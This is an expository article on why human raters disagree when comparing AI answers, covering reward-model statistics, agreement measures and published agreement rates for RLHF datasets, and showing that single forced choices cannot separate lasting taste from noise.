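# Separating Stable Individual Differences from Noise in Human Preference Disagreement

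## What a disagreement between two raters can mean

Preference disagreement arises when two raters compare the same pair of answers from an AI system and make different choices. It is common in the data that developers use to train chatbots. The raters may have different tastes, and each would make the same choice again next month. A difference between raters that persists when each of them judges again is called a stable individual difference. They may also disagree because one of them was tired or careless, or saw so little difference between the answers that the choice could have gone either way. These causes produce occasion noise, which is variation in one rater's judgments of the same item from one time to another. Any large collection of judgments presumably contains both, and it is difficult to tell how much of each.

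### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Nathan Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from a course on training chatbots with human feedback, shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two chatbots for the same prompt. One poem rhymes throughout, and the other rhymes only here and there. A rater only has to choose the better poem, but there is no answer key to check the choice against.

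Raters normally see the prompt with two answers side by side and mark their preference on a scale. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about a person, participants had five options, ranging from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". An early Anthropic project instead used eight points, and Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that an even number of points rules out a tie. A scale with no way to record a tie or the lack of an opinion is called a forced choice. Developers commonly reduce even finely graded marks to a plain A or B before training on them.

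The choices then go into a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people will prefer. It is usually a language model with a small addition that makes it output a single number, a score r, for any answer to a prompt. The standard version, which Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, sets out in full, rests on a statistical model from 1952 by Bradley and Terry. In it, the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

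P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1.39 gives the higher-scoring answer an 80% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as the model allows. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

The formula contains a score for each answer and nothing about the rater. If 80 of 100 raters choose A, the lead that best fits this pair is about 1.39, regardless of who the other 20 were or why they chose differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is an early paper that allowed for noise explicitly. The researchers trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. Raters could call two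 clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say that they could not compare them, and the researchers then dropped the pair. The model also assumed a 10% chance that a rater responds at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is far better. It did not account for raters who wanted different things.

Whether that omission matters depends on why the 20 chose B. If they have a lasting preference for long answers, a chatbot that gives everybody the short answer will serve them badly every time, and the developer should personalise. If they were merely skimming, personalising would fit the chatbot to careless clicks, so the developer should average over more raters and trust the majority. If most of the hundred had no view at all, a larger sample would only measure more precisely how people click when they have no view, and it would be better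 to ask a clearer question or let raters abstain. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) distinguishes much the same responses under the names "personalize", "denoise" and "query/abstain".

Researchers who work with labelled text usually treated disagreement as error and kept the majority's label. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between people, as distinct from errors such as slips of attention, and argued that a single aggregated label hides these differences. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, agree that disagreement on subjective questions can carry information about people's beliefs and experience, but they caution against keeping all of it because any set of labels contains some noise. To decide what to do with a particular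 pair of conflicting choices, a developer still needs to know the source of the disagreement.

### Where disagreement comes from

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, sorts the sources of disagreement by whether they lie in the material, the task or the rater. It separately marks which sources produce systematic variation and which produce random variation. For comparisons of AI answers, six sources cover most cases. They differ in whether a rater who saw the same pair of answers again would make the same choice.

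Two raters can disagree because they have different **lasting tastes**. In an example from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), someone asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer gives a numbered list of factors in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. A reader who likes brevity will pick the short one today and very probably next month. *Diverging Preferences* lists ten causes of disagreement between raters, including length, formatting, technical depth and taste in creative writing. The researchers assigned these causes by reading the pairs themselves, which is good evidence of what the raters could have differed over but weaker evidence that any particular rater's taste lasts.

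**A different reading of the criterion.** A person who has just lost a job writes to a chatbot. One answer explains how to claim benefits, and the other offers comfort. Two raters asked to pick the more "helpful" answer may disagree because one takes the word to mean "informative" and the other "emotionally supportive". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds "actionable" as another possible reading. Each rater brings the same reading the next time, so the disagreement repeats, and asking the raters again can't distinguish it from a difference in taste. The distinction still matters because Ghafouri and colleagues would consider personalising where people value different things, but would rewrite the question where people have understood it differently. The line may be hard to draw, since a person who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" may also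 want comfort.

**Near-ties.** Two raters may disagree because the answers are almost equally good. If two drafts of a polite refusal to a wedding invitation differ in only a few words, a rater who must choose one might as easily have chosen the other. Raters often report near-ties when they can. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight raters each compared 12 pairs of conversations and marked 39 of the 96 comparisons "equally good". In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which concerns AI systems that propose research ideas, human raters gave the same verdict 44% of the time and preferred opposite answers 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, one reported a tie and the other a preference. The sample was small (the 95% interval for the 44% is 30% to 58%), but it shows how much forcing raters to choose could exaggerate their disagreement.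 A rater who sees a near-tie again may well choose differently. But a rater who settles every tie by clicking on the left-hand answer will repeat those choices perfectly if the answers keep their positions, even though the choices express no preference between the answers.

Two raters can disagree because one of them wasn't paying attention. A rater with the television on might pick a cake recipe without noticing that it leaves out the eggs, but catch the omission on another day. Carelessness can be a lasting trait, but a careless rater is unlikely to repeat the same individual choices.

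**Fatigue.** In the first hour, a rater might read both answers to the end and prefer the thorough one, then in the fifth hour prefer the short one because it is short. Kraus and Kroll recommend short tasks for this reason. Whether the rater repeats a choice depends on when the second judgment takes place. A rater who is fresh both times will be consistent, and one who is exhausted both times may be too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that if raters' states vary independently around a stable preference, their effects shrink as the number of judgments grows. But if a whole workforce is under the same strain for months and it pushes choices in one direction, averaging leaves the bias in place. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test and does not measure it in preference data.

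Two raters can disagree because one or both have no opinion. For example, a rater who has never thought about fishing quotas may have to say which of two summaries of a quota dispute is fairer because the form requires an answer. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude, and the rater has no underlying opinion that would lead them to give the same answer again. A milder case is the constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

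An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that raters can hold their choices loosely. Fifty people compared AI answers and then justified each choice on a separate page. In 200 trials, that page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their pick. They missed 91% of the swaps, and some praised specific merits of the rejected answer. Wu concludes that averaging cannot fix the problem, because framing and context shape constructed preferences systematically. But the participants could no longer see the two answers side by side, so they may have missed swaps because they remembered unfamiliar text poorly. The result does not establish that they would have chosen differently if they had compared the pair again.

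### Measuring agreement

Two measurements help distinguish these sources. Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same judgment on the same item. Test-retest agreement, or intra-rater agreement, is how often one rater gives the same judgment on seeing the same item again. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) notes that if the second viewing comes too soon for the rater to judge the item anew, the researcher may be testing memory. The paper proposes reading the two figures together. Raters who disagree with each other but are consistent with themselves probably hold different perspectives, whereas low figures on both suggest an ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work.

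The simplest way to report either is a percentage. Percentages flatter the raters, because two people who answered without looking would still agree some of the time. The usual correction is kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives as

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each option. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative when raters agree less often than chance would predict.

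Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs and agree on 68 of them, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time. By chance, they would both pick left on 25% of the pairs (0.5 × 0.5) and both pick right on another 25%, so the expected agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36. The expected kappa would be the same for raters who always agreed on 36 of the pairs and tossed coins over the other 64, since the coins would match about 32 times.

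If both raters instead pick the left-hand answer 80% of the time, with the same 68 agreements, the expected agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to zero. A kappa value therefore means little without knowing how often each rater chose each side. Correcting for chance also does not identify the source of the remaining disagreement.

### Two populations with the same agreement

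How much agreement should one expect on a single pair? Call the answers A and B, and let two people choose independently, each with probability p of choosing A. They both choose A with probability p × p. They both choose B with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). The chance that they agree is the sum:

p² + (1 − p)²

This falls quickly from 100%, to 82% at p = 0.9, 58% at p = 0.7, and 52% at p = 0.6, which is barely better than a coin toss. The formula applies to a single pair. For a whole dataset, one has to apply it to each pair and average the results, which is not the same as putting an average p into the formula.

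Take p = 0.8. The chance of agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%.

The first case is a hypothetical large population of perfectly consistent raters, in which 80% always choose A and the other 20% always choose B. If two raters are drawn at random, there is a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance that both choose A and a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance that both choose B. They therefore agree 68% of the time, and the 32% disagreement comes entirely from lasting differences in taste.

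Two raters can also agree 68% of the time when everyone has the same taste. If every rater wavers, choosing A on 80% of occasions and B on the rest, two raters both choose A with probability 64% and both choose B with probability 4%. Mixtures of steady and wavering raters also give 68%, provided that the average chance of choosing A is 80%.

If a developer collects one choice from each of a thousand raters, and about 800 choose A and 200 choose B, the 200 may consistently prefer B. Or they may be just like the other 800, in which case about four in five of them would choose A if asked again. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no analysis of such single anonymous choices can tell these two populations apart.

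## How often raters agree in datasets used to train AI models

When several raters compare the same pairs of AI answers, most published agreement rates lie between about 60% and 80%. Two raters choosing at random would agree on 50% of pairs, or on 33% if a tie were an equally likely third option. The studies differ considerably in design, so a ten-point gap between two datasets may have nothing to do with how varied the raters' tastes are.

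### Early datasets

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports how often raters agreed when they compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers hired raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms. In a paid training round, the raters could sometimes see which summary the researchers preferred and why. Only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. These raters agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons in the training data. The researchers agreed with one another on only 73%, give or take four points, when they compared summaries from a single model.

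The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, about 80% when one came from a model and the other from a person, and about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. The higher agreement after discussion could mean that talking revealed oversights, or that it persuaded people to give up preferences they would otherwise have kept.

About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that these contractors, who had passed a screening test, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who took no such test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The two groups may have judged different material, which could explain why the screened group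 agreed less.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower figure, about 63%, for Anthropic's early chatbot data. This figure measures a different kind of agreement, between crowdworkers and Anthropic's own researchers, on about 320 comparisons. The crowdworkers were chatting with a model and chose which of two replies to continue with, so they knew what they wanted from the conversation, while a researcher reading it afterwards had to guess. Anthropic also let the workers define "helpful" by their own intuitions and did not select them for agreement. The researchers suspected that the sample was harder than the rest of the data, because their model's accuracy was several points lower on it.

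Much of the disagreement between raters in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) involved ties. Fifty-eight raters, mostly graduate students, compared six chatbots' answers to 80 questions. They could declare a tie but were asked to do so sparingly. On the opening questions, two raters gave the same verdict 63% of the time, or 81% when ties were left out. The paper's vote counts (721 with ties, 479 without) imply that one rater declared a tie and the other preferred an answer in about 24% of the comparisons between raters, and that the two preferred different answers in only about 13%.

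### Newer datasets

Several newer datasets have more than one judgment for every pair. MultiPref has four for each of its 10,461 pairs, two from people with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trained reward models on part of MultiPref, found that 26% of the judgments were ties.

NVIDIA produced both HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. For HelpSteer2, raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 and also compared the two answers on a six-step scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) left out a tie option so that raters would look harder at small differences. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same scale for over 40,000 pairs and recruited software engineers to rate the code and people with science degrees to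 rate the science.

Three smaller studies report agreement as plain percentages. Dsouza and Kovatchev (*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, 2025) gave 720 pairs from Anthropic's data to members of a graduate computing course, with deliberately general instructions. Jin, Shen and colleagues (*TaP*, 2025) asked PhD students to judge 300 pairs of Chinese answers on university subjects. Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (*AttuneBench*, 2026) worked with emotional conversations between people and chatbots.

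| Data | Raters | Judgments per pair | Tie option | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 227 experts and crowdworkers | 4 | Yes | Weighted kappa 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2, from scores | A vendor's raters | 3–5 | Equal scores possible | Weighted kappa 0.39 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | A vendor's raters | 3–5 | No | Weighted kappa 0.49 raw, 0.88 filtered |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400, many of them specialists | 3–5 | No | Weighted kappa 0.89 filtered |
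| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 33 students | 2 | Yes | 59%, weighted kappa 0.40 |
| Jin and colleagues | 3 PhD students | 3 | Yes | 77–80% |
| Lubrano and colleagues | 3 raters | 3 | Winner only | 49–63%, mean 57.6%, kappa −0.02 to 0.23 |

The kappas for MultiPref and the HelpSteer2 scores come from Zhang and colleagues. A weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones, so "much better" against "much worse" lowers the kappa far more than "slightly better" against "slightly worse". It therefore can't be compared directly with the plain kappa in the last row.

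The AttuneBench figure also needs caution because it comes from a pilot with seven conversations, in which raters predicted which replies another person had preferred. Raters who share a taste can still guess differently about someone else's. One of the three raters had been the participant in one of the conversations. Weeks later, this rater's predictions matched only 60% of the choices they had made as the participant, although one conversation is too little to generalise from.

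### Why the rates are hard to compare

The treatment of ties can move a rate by more than ten points without any change in the judgments. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that two raters chose the same option on 59% of pairs, and that on 81% they either did so or at least one had no preference. About 20% of all judgments were "no preference". From these three figures one can work out the rest:

- both raters picked the same answer on about 50% of pairs
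- they picked opposite answers on 19%
- only one of them had a preference on 22%
- neither had a preference on 9%

If the form had forced a choice and everyone without a preference had chosen at random, agreement would have been about 65%. If the researchers had dropped every pair with a "no preference", it would have been 72%. A paper could therefore report 59%, 65%, 72% or 81% agreement for the same raters with the same opinions. Raters have opposite preferences fairly rarely in the studies that allow ties: 19% here, about 13% in MT-Bench, and 10% in *Distill, Debate, Discover*.

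Raters will also agree more in a dataset where one answer in each pair is clearly better than in one where the answers are close, even if the raters are the same. Jin and colleagues point out that their raters' agreement of nearly 80% exceeds the 60–75% common in earlier work. But their answers came from 65 models, the largest several hundred times the size of the smallest. An algorithm then picked five dissimilar answers per prompt, always including GPT-4's. Many of the resulting pairs were probably easy to judge. In MT-Bench, agreement between GPT-4 and the human raters rose from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

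Agreement also varies with the question raters are asked. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports agreement of 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when crowdworkers judged the two separately, but 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. An overall preference requires each person to weigh helpfulness against safety, and people may weigh them differently. It is unknown whether each person would use the same weights again.

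Researchers also select and train raters in different ways. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, researchers gave 50 candidates a qualifying test of ten pairs in which one answer was plainly better, and recruited 16 who got at least nine right. On ordinary pairs, agreement was still only 67.0% when each rater was compared with the others, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across kinds of task. So it seems unlikely that most of the disagreement came from people who couldn't or wouldn't do the job, though someone who passes a short test may still tire later. Training can also affect how strongly raters express themselves. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from one vendor mostly marked one answer as clearly better, while another vendor's raters, who handled the non-English pairs, mostly marked small differences. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first vendor trained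 its raters to give stronger judgments, but the non-English prompts may also have been easier, which would make the answers closer in quality.

### What filtering does to the figures

The largest differences in the table come from removing disagreement before measuring agreement. The raw choices in HelpSteer2-Preference had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped the pairs, about 10%, where those three were more than two points apart on the scale from −3 to 3. These two steps raised kappa to 0.843. Excluding the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

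Suppose four raters give a pair of answers the scores −3, 1, 2 and 2. The procedure discards the −3, finds the other three within a point of one another, and records a preference of 2. The pair now counts as one on which raters agree, and the data no longer show that one rater thought the other answer was much better. That rater may have misread the prompt, or may have a lasting dislike of long answers.

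This is a sensible way to get clear training examples, but a poor way to learn how much people agree. Picking the three closest of five ratings would produce agreement even if the ratings were random. HelpSteer3-Preference was filtered in much the same way, so its kappa of 0.890 describes the filtered data and can't be compared with MultiPref's unfiltered 0.27. The paper's reason for dropping pairs with widely spread ratings is that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. The filter therefore removes disagreement from both causes, which one would want to tell apart.

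When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped only the 13% of pairs with the widest disagreement, raw agreement rose from 59% to 67% and kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.64.

### How many raters make a reliable average

Percentages and kappas describe pairs of raters. A developer who averages over several raters may care more about whether the average would come out the same with a different group. The usual measure of this is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from the items themselves. For a single rater it is

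r = V_item / (V_item + V_rater + V_rest)

V_item is the variance in how appealing answers are in general. V_rater is the variance in how generous raters are. V_rest is the remaining variance, including individual raters' tastes for particular answers and random variation between rating occasions.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) measured how consistently people rated 200 chatbot answers to 100 prompts. One group of participants read the answers and another heard a synthetic voice speak them. Each person judged 20 pairs, rating both answers on a slider from 1 ("Terrible") to 100 ("Perfect") that hid the number. The researchers excluded 12 of the 106 participants for failing an attention check that paired a coherent answer with a nonsensical one. This left about nine ratings for each answer in each format. The average of those ratings had a reliability of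 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. By the usual conventions, the reliability is close to good for text and good for audio.

What does this imply about one rater? When k raters judge each answer, averaging leaves V_item as it was and divides the other two variances by k. Putting that into the definition gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which converts the reliability r of one rater into the reliability R of an average of k:

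R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Solving for r gives

r = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

With nine raters, r = 0.74 / (9 − 8 × 0.74) = 0.24 for text and r = 0.81 / (9 − 8 × 0.81) = 0.32 for audio. Broukhim and colleagues also estimated the single-rater figures directly and obtained 0.241 for text and 0.312 for audio. The audio figures differ slightly because of rounding and because the audio answers had slightly more than nine raters on average.

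About a quarter of the variance in one person's rating of a written answer reflects what raters in general would agree on. Averaging three raters' scores would raise reliability to 0.49, and averaging four would raise it to 0.56. Reaching 0.90 would take about 29 raters. Developers who collect one judgment per pair, as the summarisation project usually did, are therefore training on individually unreliable labels and relying on a large number of pairs to compensate.

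The remaining three quarters, V_rest, combines lasting personal taste with passing error, so it can't all be read as noise. Averaging shrinks both. A reliability of 0.74 means that another nine people would probably produce similar averages, but those nine could disagree sharply among themselves, and keep disagreeing in the same way for years. The ICC also treats every answer as a separate item, so some of V_item may come from prompts to which both answers were good. That variance doesn't help anyone choose between the two.

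For each prompt, Broukhim and colleagues checked whether readers and listeners favoured the same answer on average. They did for 53 of 100 prompts, about what would be expected by chance. Many of the answer pairs were probably near-ties, since agreement rose when the researchers counted only pairs with a clear winner. Their model of individual trials also suggested that hearing the answers shifted preferences in opposite directions on different prompts. Even the part of a judgment that raters share may therefore depend on whether they read or hear the answers.

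### What the disagreements appear to be about

Zhang and colleagues read the pairs on which raters had disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Pairs whose raters preferred different answers, excluding those with only ties or slight preferences, made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, raters on both sides thought their answer was significantly better.

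The researchers derived their ten causes from 100 such pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. The shares add up to more than 100% because one pair can have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
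| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| The chatbot's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors and made-up content | 14% | 24% |

In samples of 50 to 100 pairs, a share of 20% has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 11 percentage points either way, so only the broad pattern is reliable. Length is a prominent factor in disagreements in both datasets, and outright errors in the answers account for a minority of cases. Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influenced over 75% of disagreements, and conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error.

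The readers found so many differences in length, format and tone that the pairs could not have been mostly near-identical answers. The taxonomy also shows which features a repeat study should vary.

The method does not fully support the conclusion about predilections. No one asked the raters why they chose as they did, and the researchers classified only pairs on which raters disagreed. Answers from different chatbots nearly always differ in length or layout, so without classifying the pairs on which everyone agreed, it is hard to know whether these differences cause disagreement or are just as common when raters agree. In the "errors" category, one rater may have missed a mistake that another caught, or both may have seen it and cared to different degrees. The researchers' own labels were only moderately consistent, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. They also could not tell from reading the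 answers whether any of these disagreements would last.

Some evidence suggests that raters often disagree on different items when the judging method changes. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people judge the same material twice, once by choosing between two answers and once by scoring each answer alone from 1 to 5. If lasting differences in taste drove the disagreements, they should appear on mostly the same pairs both times. The correlation between the two patterns of disagreement was only 0.2, and the sets of strongly disputed items overlapped by about a quarter. A rater's scores agreed with their own direct choice on 60% of pairs, barely more than the 59% agreement between two different people choosing directly.

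The paper concludes that disagreement depends more on the task's format than on the individual items. That may be right, but inconsistency within raters would produce the same pattern, and the study didn't repeat either of the two formats it compared. With only two raters per item, the measure of disagreement on each item is also very rough, which by itself would weaken the correlation.

### Why agreement is not a ceiling on accuracy

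Researchers often compare a reward model's accuracy with the rate at which its raters agree, but a model can exceed that rate. InstructGPT's reward models came close to it, predicting the choices of the raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, while those raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. With ties excluded, GPT-4 matched human raters 85% of the time in MT-Bench, while the humans matched each other 81% of the time. Jin and colleagues found that one language model agreed with one of the PhD students on 90% of pairs, while no two students agreed on more than 80%.

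The MT-Bench figure may partly reflect GPT-4's influence on the raters, because the website showed them its reasoning whenever they had chosen differently, and they were willing to change their vote in 34% of those cases. Even without that influence, a model that always predicts the majority's choice will tend to agree with raters more often than they agree with each other. In the earlier example of a pair with an 80–20 split, two raters agree 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts A matches a rater 80% of the time, because the model never departs from the majority.

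In general, if a share m of choices goes to the more popular answer, the model's advantage over a second rater is

m − (m² + (1 − m)²) = (1 − m) × (2m − 1)

The model's accuracy is never lower than the rate at which two raters agree. The two are equal when raters are unanimous or evenly split, and the gap is largest when 75% of raters are in the majority (m = 0.75). In that case, the model is right 75% of the time and two raters agree 62.5% of the time.

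Taking a majority vote among raters can raise agreement. In the summarisation project, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three raters did so 77% of the time. The expected figure for three raters would be 78% if raters split in the same proportion on every pair of summaries and the researchers' choices followed the same split.

For a model that doesn't know who is judging, the accuracy ceiling is the average majority share, m, over all pairs. An agreement rate gives only a range for this ceiling. Suppose agreement is 72.6%. If every pair has the same split, that split must be about 84 to 16, and a perfect predictor of the majority would be right 84% of the time. If instead about 45% of the pairs are unanimous and the rest are evenly split, the same predictor would be right only 72.6% of the time. The agreement rate is the lowest possible ceiling.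 InstructGPT's reward models may have been at their limit or more than ten points below it.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also reports a test in which the researchers split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and evaluated them on the fifth. Accuracy at predicting preferences fell only slightly, from 72.4% for raters in the training groups to 69.6% for those in the held-out group. The groups evidently had much in common, but each contained several people, so individual differences could have cancelled out.

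A model that beats the agreement rate has therefore not necessarily learned anything about individuals. Its accuracy can distinguish stable differences between people from inconsistency within each person only if it is told whose choice it is predicting. If 80% of people always choose A and 20% always choose B, a model that has learned each person's taste could approach 100% accuracy. If everyone instead chooses A 80% of the time, identifying the person doesn't help, and the limit is 80%.

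## Why one label per rater cannot separate taste from noise

When 80% of raters choose A and 20% choose B, there may be nobody who prefers B. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A and the other 40% have no preference. The form has no option for "no preference", so the 40% choose at random. Half of them choose A, which brings the totals to 80% for A and 20% for B. Saravanan and colleagues work out which populations could produce a given split, and what a developer would have to ask to distinguish them.

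### Three quantities behind one split

In this model, a rater who looks at a pair prefers A (scored +1), prefers B (−1) or has no strict preference (0), which includes ties, answers the rater can't compare and refusals to judge. A rater's average score for the pair, m, is their chance of preferring A minus their chance of preferring B. For example, m is 1 for someone who always prefers A, 0.6 for someone who prefers A on 80% of occasions and B on the rest, and 0 for someone who never has a preference.

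Three quantities describe the population's response to the pair:

- μ, the average preference, is the mean of m across raters.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of m across raters. It is 0 if all raters share the same odds, and 1 if half of them always prefer A and the other half always prefer B.
- α is the share of responses with no strict preference.

The variance of the recorded choices can be large even when τ is zero, as happens when every rater wavers in the same way.

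The model assumes that raters with no preference toss a fair coin when the form forces them to choose. The share of choices that go to A is then (1 + μ) / 2, so an 80–20 split means μ = 0.6. Neither τ nor α appears in that formula. This is the heart of the paper's theorem: anonymous forced choices, one per rater, fix μ and nothing else. The other two quantities can take any values within these limits:

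α ≤ 1 − |μ|

τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

For the 80–20 split, α can be anything from 0 to 0.4. If it were higher, the coin tosses alone would give B more than 20% of the choices. The limit on τ follows because m² can't exceed a rater's chance of having a preference. The average of m² is therefore at most 1 − α, and subtracting μ² from that average gives the variance. With α = 0, τ can be anything from 0 to 0.64. Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within the limits corresponds to a possible population.

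Collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose two populations produce the same split, and a developer uses a rule to decide which one generated the data. The data follow the same distribution in both cases, so the developer will pick the first population equally often whether or not it is the correct one. The rule's two error rates therefore add up to 100%, which is no better than guessing.

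The theorem's model does not assume that a rater's tastes carry over from one pair to another. With that assumption, a dataset that records who made each choice may provide evidence of lasting taste even if nobody judges a pair twice, for example if the same people keep choosing the shorter answer.

### Three populations that split 50–50

The paper's clearest illustration is an even split, where μ = 0. Three very different populations produce it:

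| Population | τ | α | One forced choice each | Same rater asked twice | "No preference" offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flippers | 0 | 0 | 50% A, 50% B | Half reverse | 50% A, 50% B |
| Two settled camps | 1 | 0 | 50% A, 50% B | Nobody reverses | 50% A, 50% B |
| People with no preference | 0 | 1 | 50% A, 50% B | Half reverse | Everyone takes it |

The coin-flippers prefer one answer each time, but which one they prefer changes from one occasion to the next. For example, someone might choose between a soup recipe and a salad recipe according to the weather. The people with no preference never favour either recipe and pick one only because they have to.

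Asking the same raters twice identifies the two settled camps but doesn't distinguish the other populations from each other. Offering a "no preference" option identifies the people who have no preference, but it can't distinguish coin-flippers from settled camps. A developer who wants both τ and α needs both changes to the form.

### What a second judgment adds

Let q be one rater's chance of choosing A on a forced-choice form, including any coin tosses. If the rater judges the pair twice and the judgments are independent, the chance of a reversal is 2q(1 − q), since the rater can choose A and then B, or B and then A. Averaged over all raters, the rate at which people disagree with themselves is

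D_same = 2 × (mean of q) − 2 × (mean of q²)

Now take two different raters at random, and write Q for the mean of q. Each chooses A with probability Q, so the rate at which they disagree is

D_diff = 2Q(1 − Q) = 2Q − 2Q²

Subtracting one from the other leaves

D_diff − D_same = 2 × (mean of q² − Q²) = 2 × variance of q

Because m = 2q − 1, the variance of m is four times the variance of q, and so

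D_diff − D_same = τ / 2

The persistent part of the disagreement is thus the amount by which raters disagree with each other more than they disagree with themselves.

Suppose 60% of choices go to A and 40% to B. Two different raters then disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. If raters who see the pair again reverse themselves 26% of the time, the remaining 22 percentage points of disagreement are persistent, and τ = 0.44.

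For a single pair, test-retest kappa is the share of the disagreement that persists. Raters agree with themselves 74% of the time, and two different raters agree 52% of the time. Taking the 52% as the expected agreement, kappa is (0.74 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.22 / 0.48 = 0.46. Across a dataset, one can calculate the average τ by averaging both disagreement rates over all the pairs and doubling the gap between them.

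Estimates of τ for a single pair are rough. If 100 raters judge the pair twice and 26 of them reverse, the margin of error on the reversal rate is about 9 points, so τ could plausibly lie between about 0.27 and 0.61. Estimating μ from a handful of raters also biases the estimate of τ downward, because the square of a noisy estimate is too large on average. Saravanan and colleagues show that this bias is (1 − μ²) / n, where n is the number of single choices, and give a correction. With four raters and a true split of 60–40, the uncorrected estimate would be 0.24 too low on average, more than half of the 0.44 in the example.

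### The true-and-error model

A τ of 0.44 is a variance, so it does not mean that 44% of raters have a lasting preference. Converting it into a share of raters requires a further assumption. Psychologists who study gambling choices have a simple model that includes one.

When people choose between $40 for certain and a 50% chance of $100, some take the cash and others gamble, and the same person may choose differently on another occasion. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, point out that part or all of the apparent difference between people could be instability within each person. Their method is one of the "true-and-error" models that Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, traces to work by Lichtenstein and Slovic in 1971. In these models, everyone has a true preference but sometimes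 fails to express it because they misread the problem, misremember it or press the wrong key.

In the version for a group of people, a share p truly prefers A, the rest truly prefer B, and everyone errs at the same rate e, which is below one half. When each person judges the pair twice, the model predicts:

A both times = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

B both times = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²

one of each = 2e(1 − e)

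The reversal rate depends only on e, because a reversal always takes one error and one correct response, whichever answer the person prefers.

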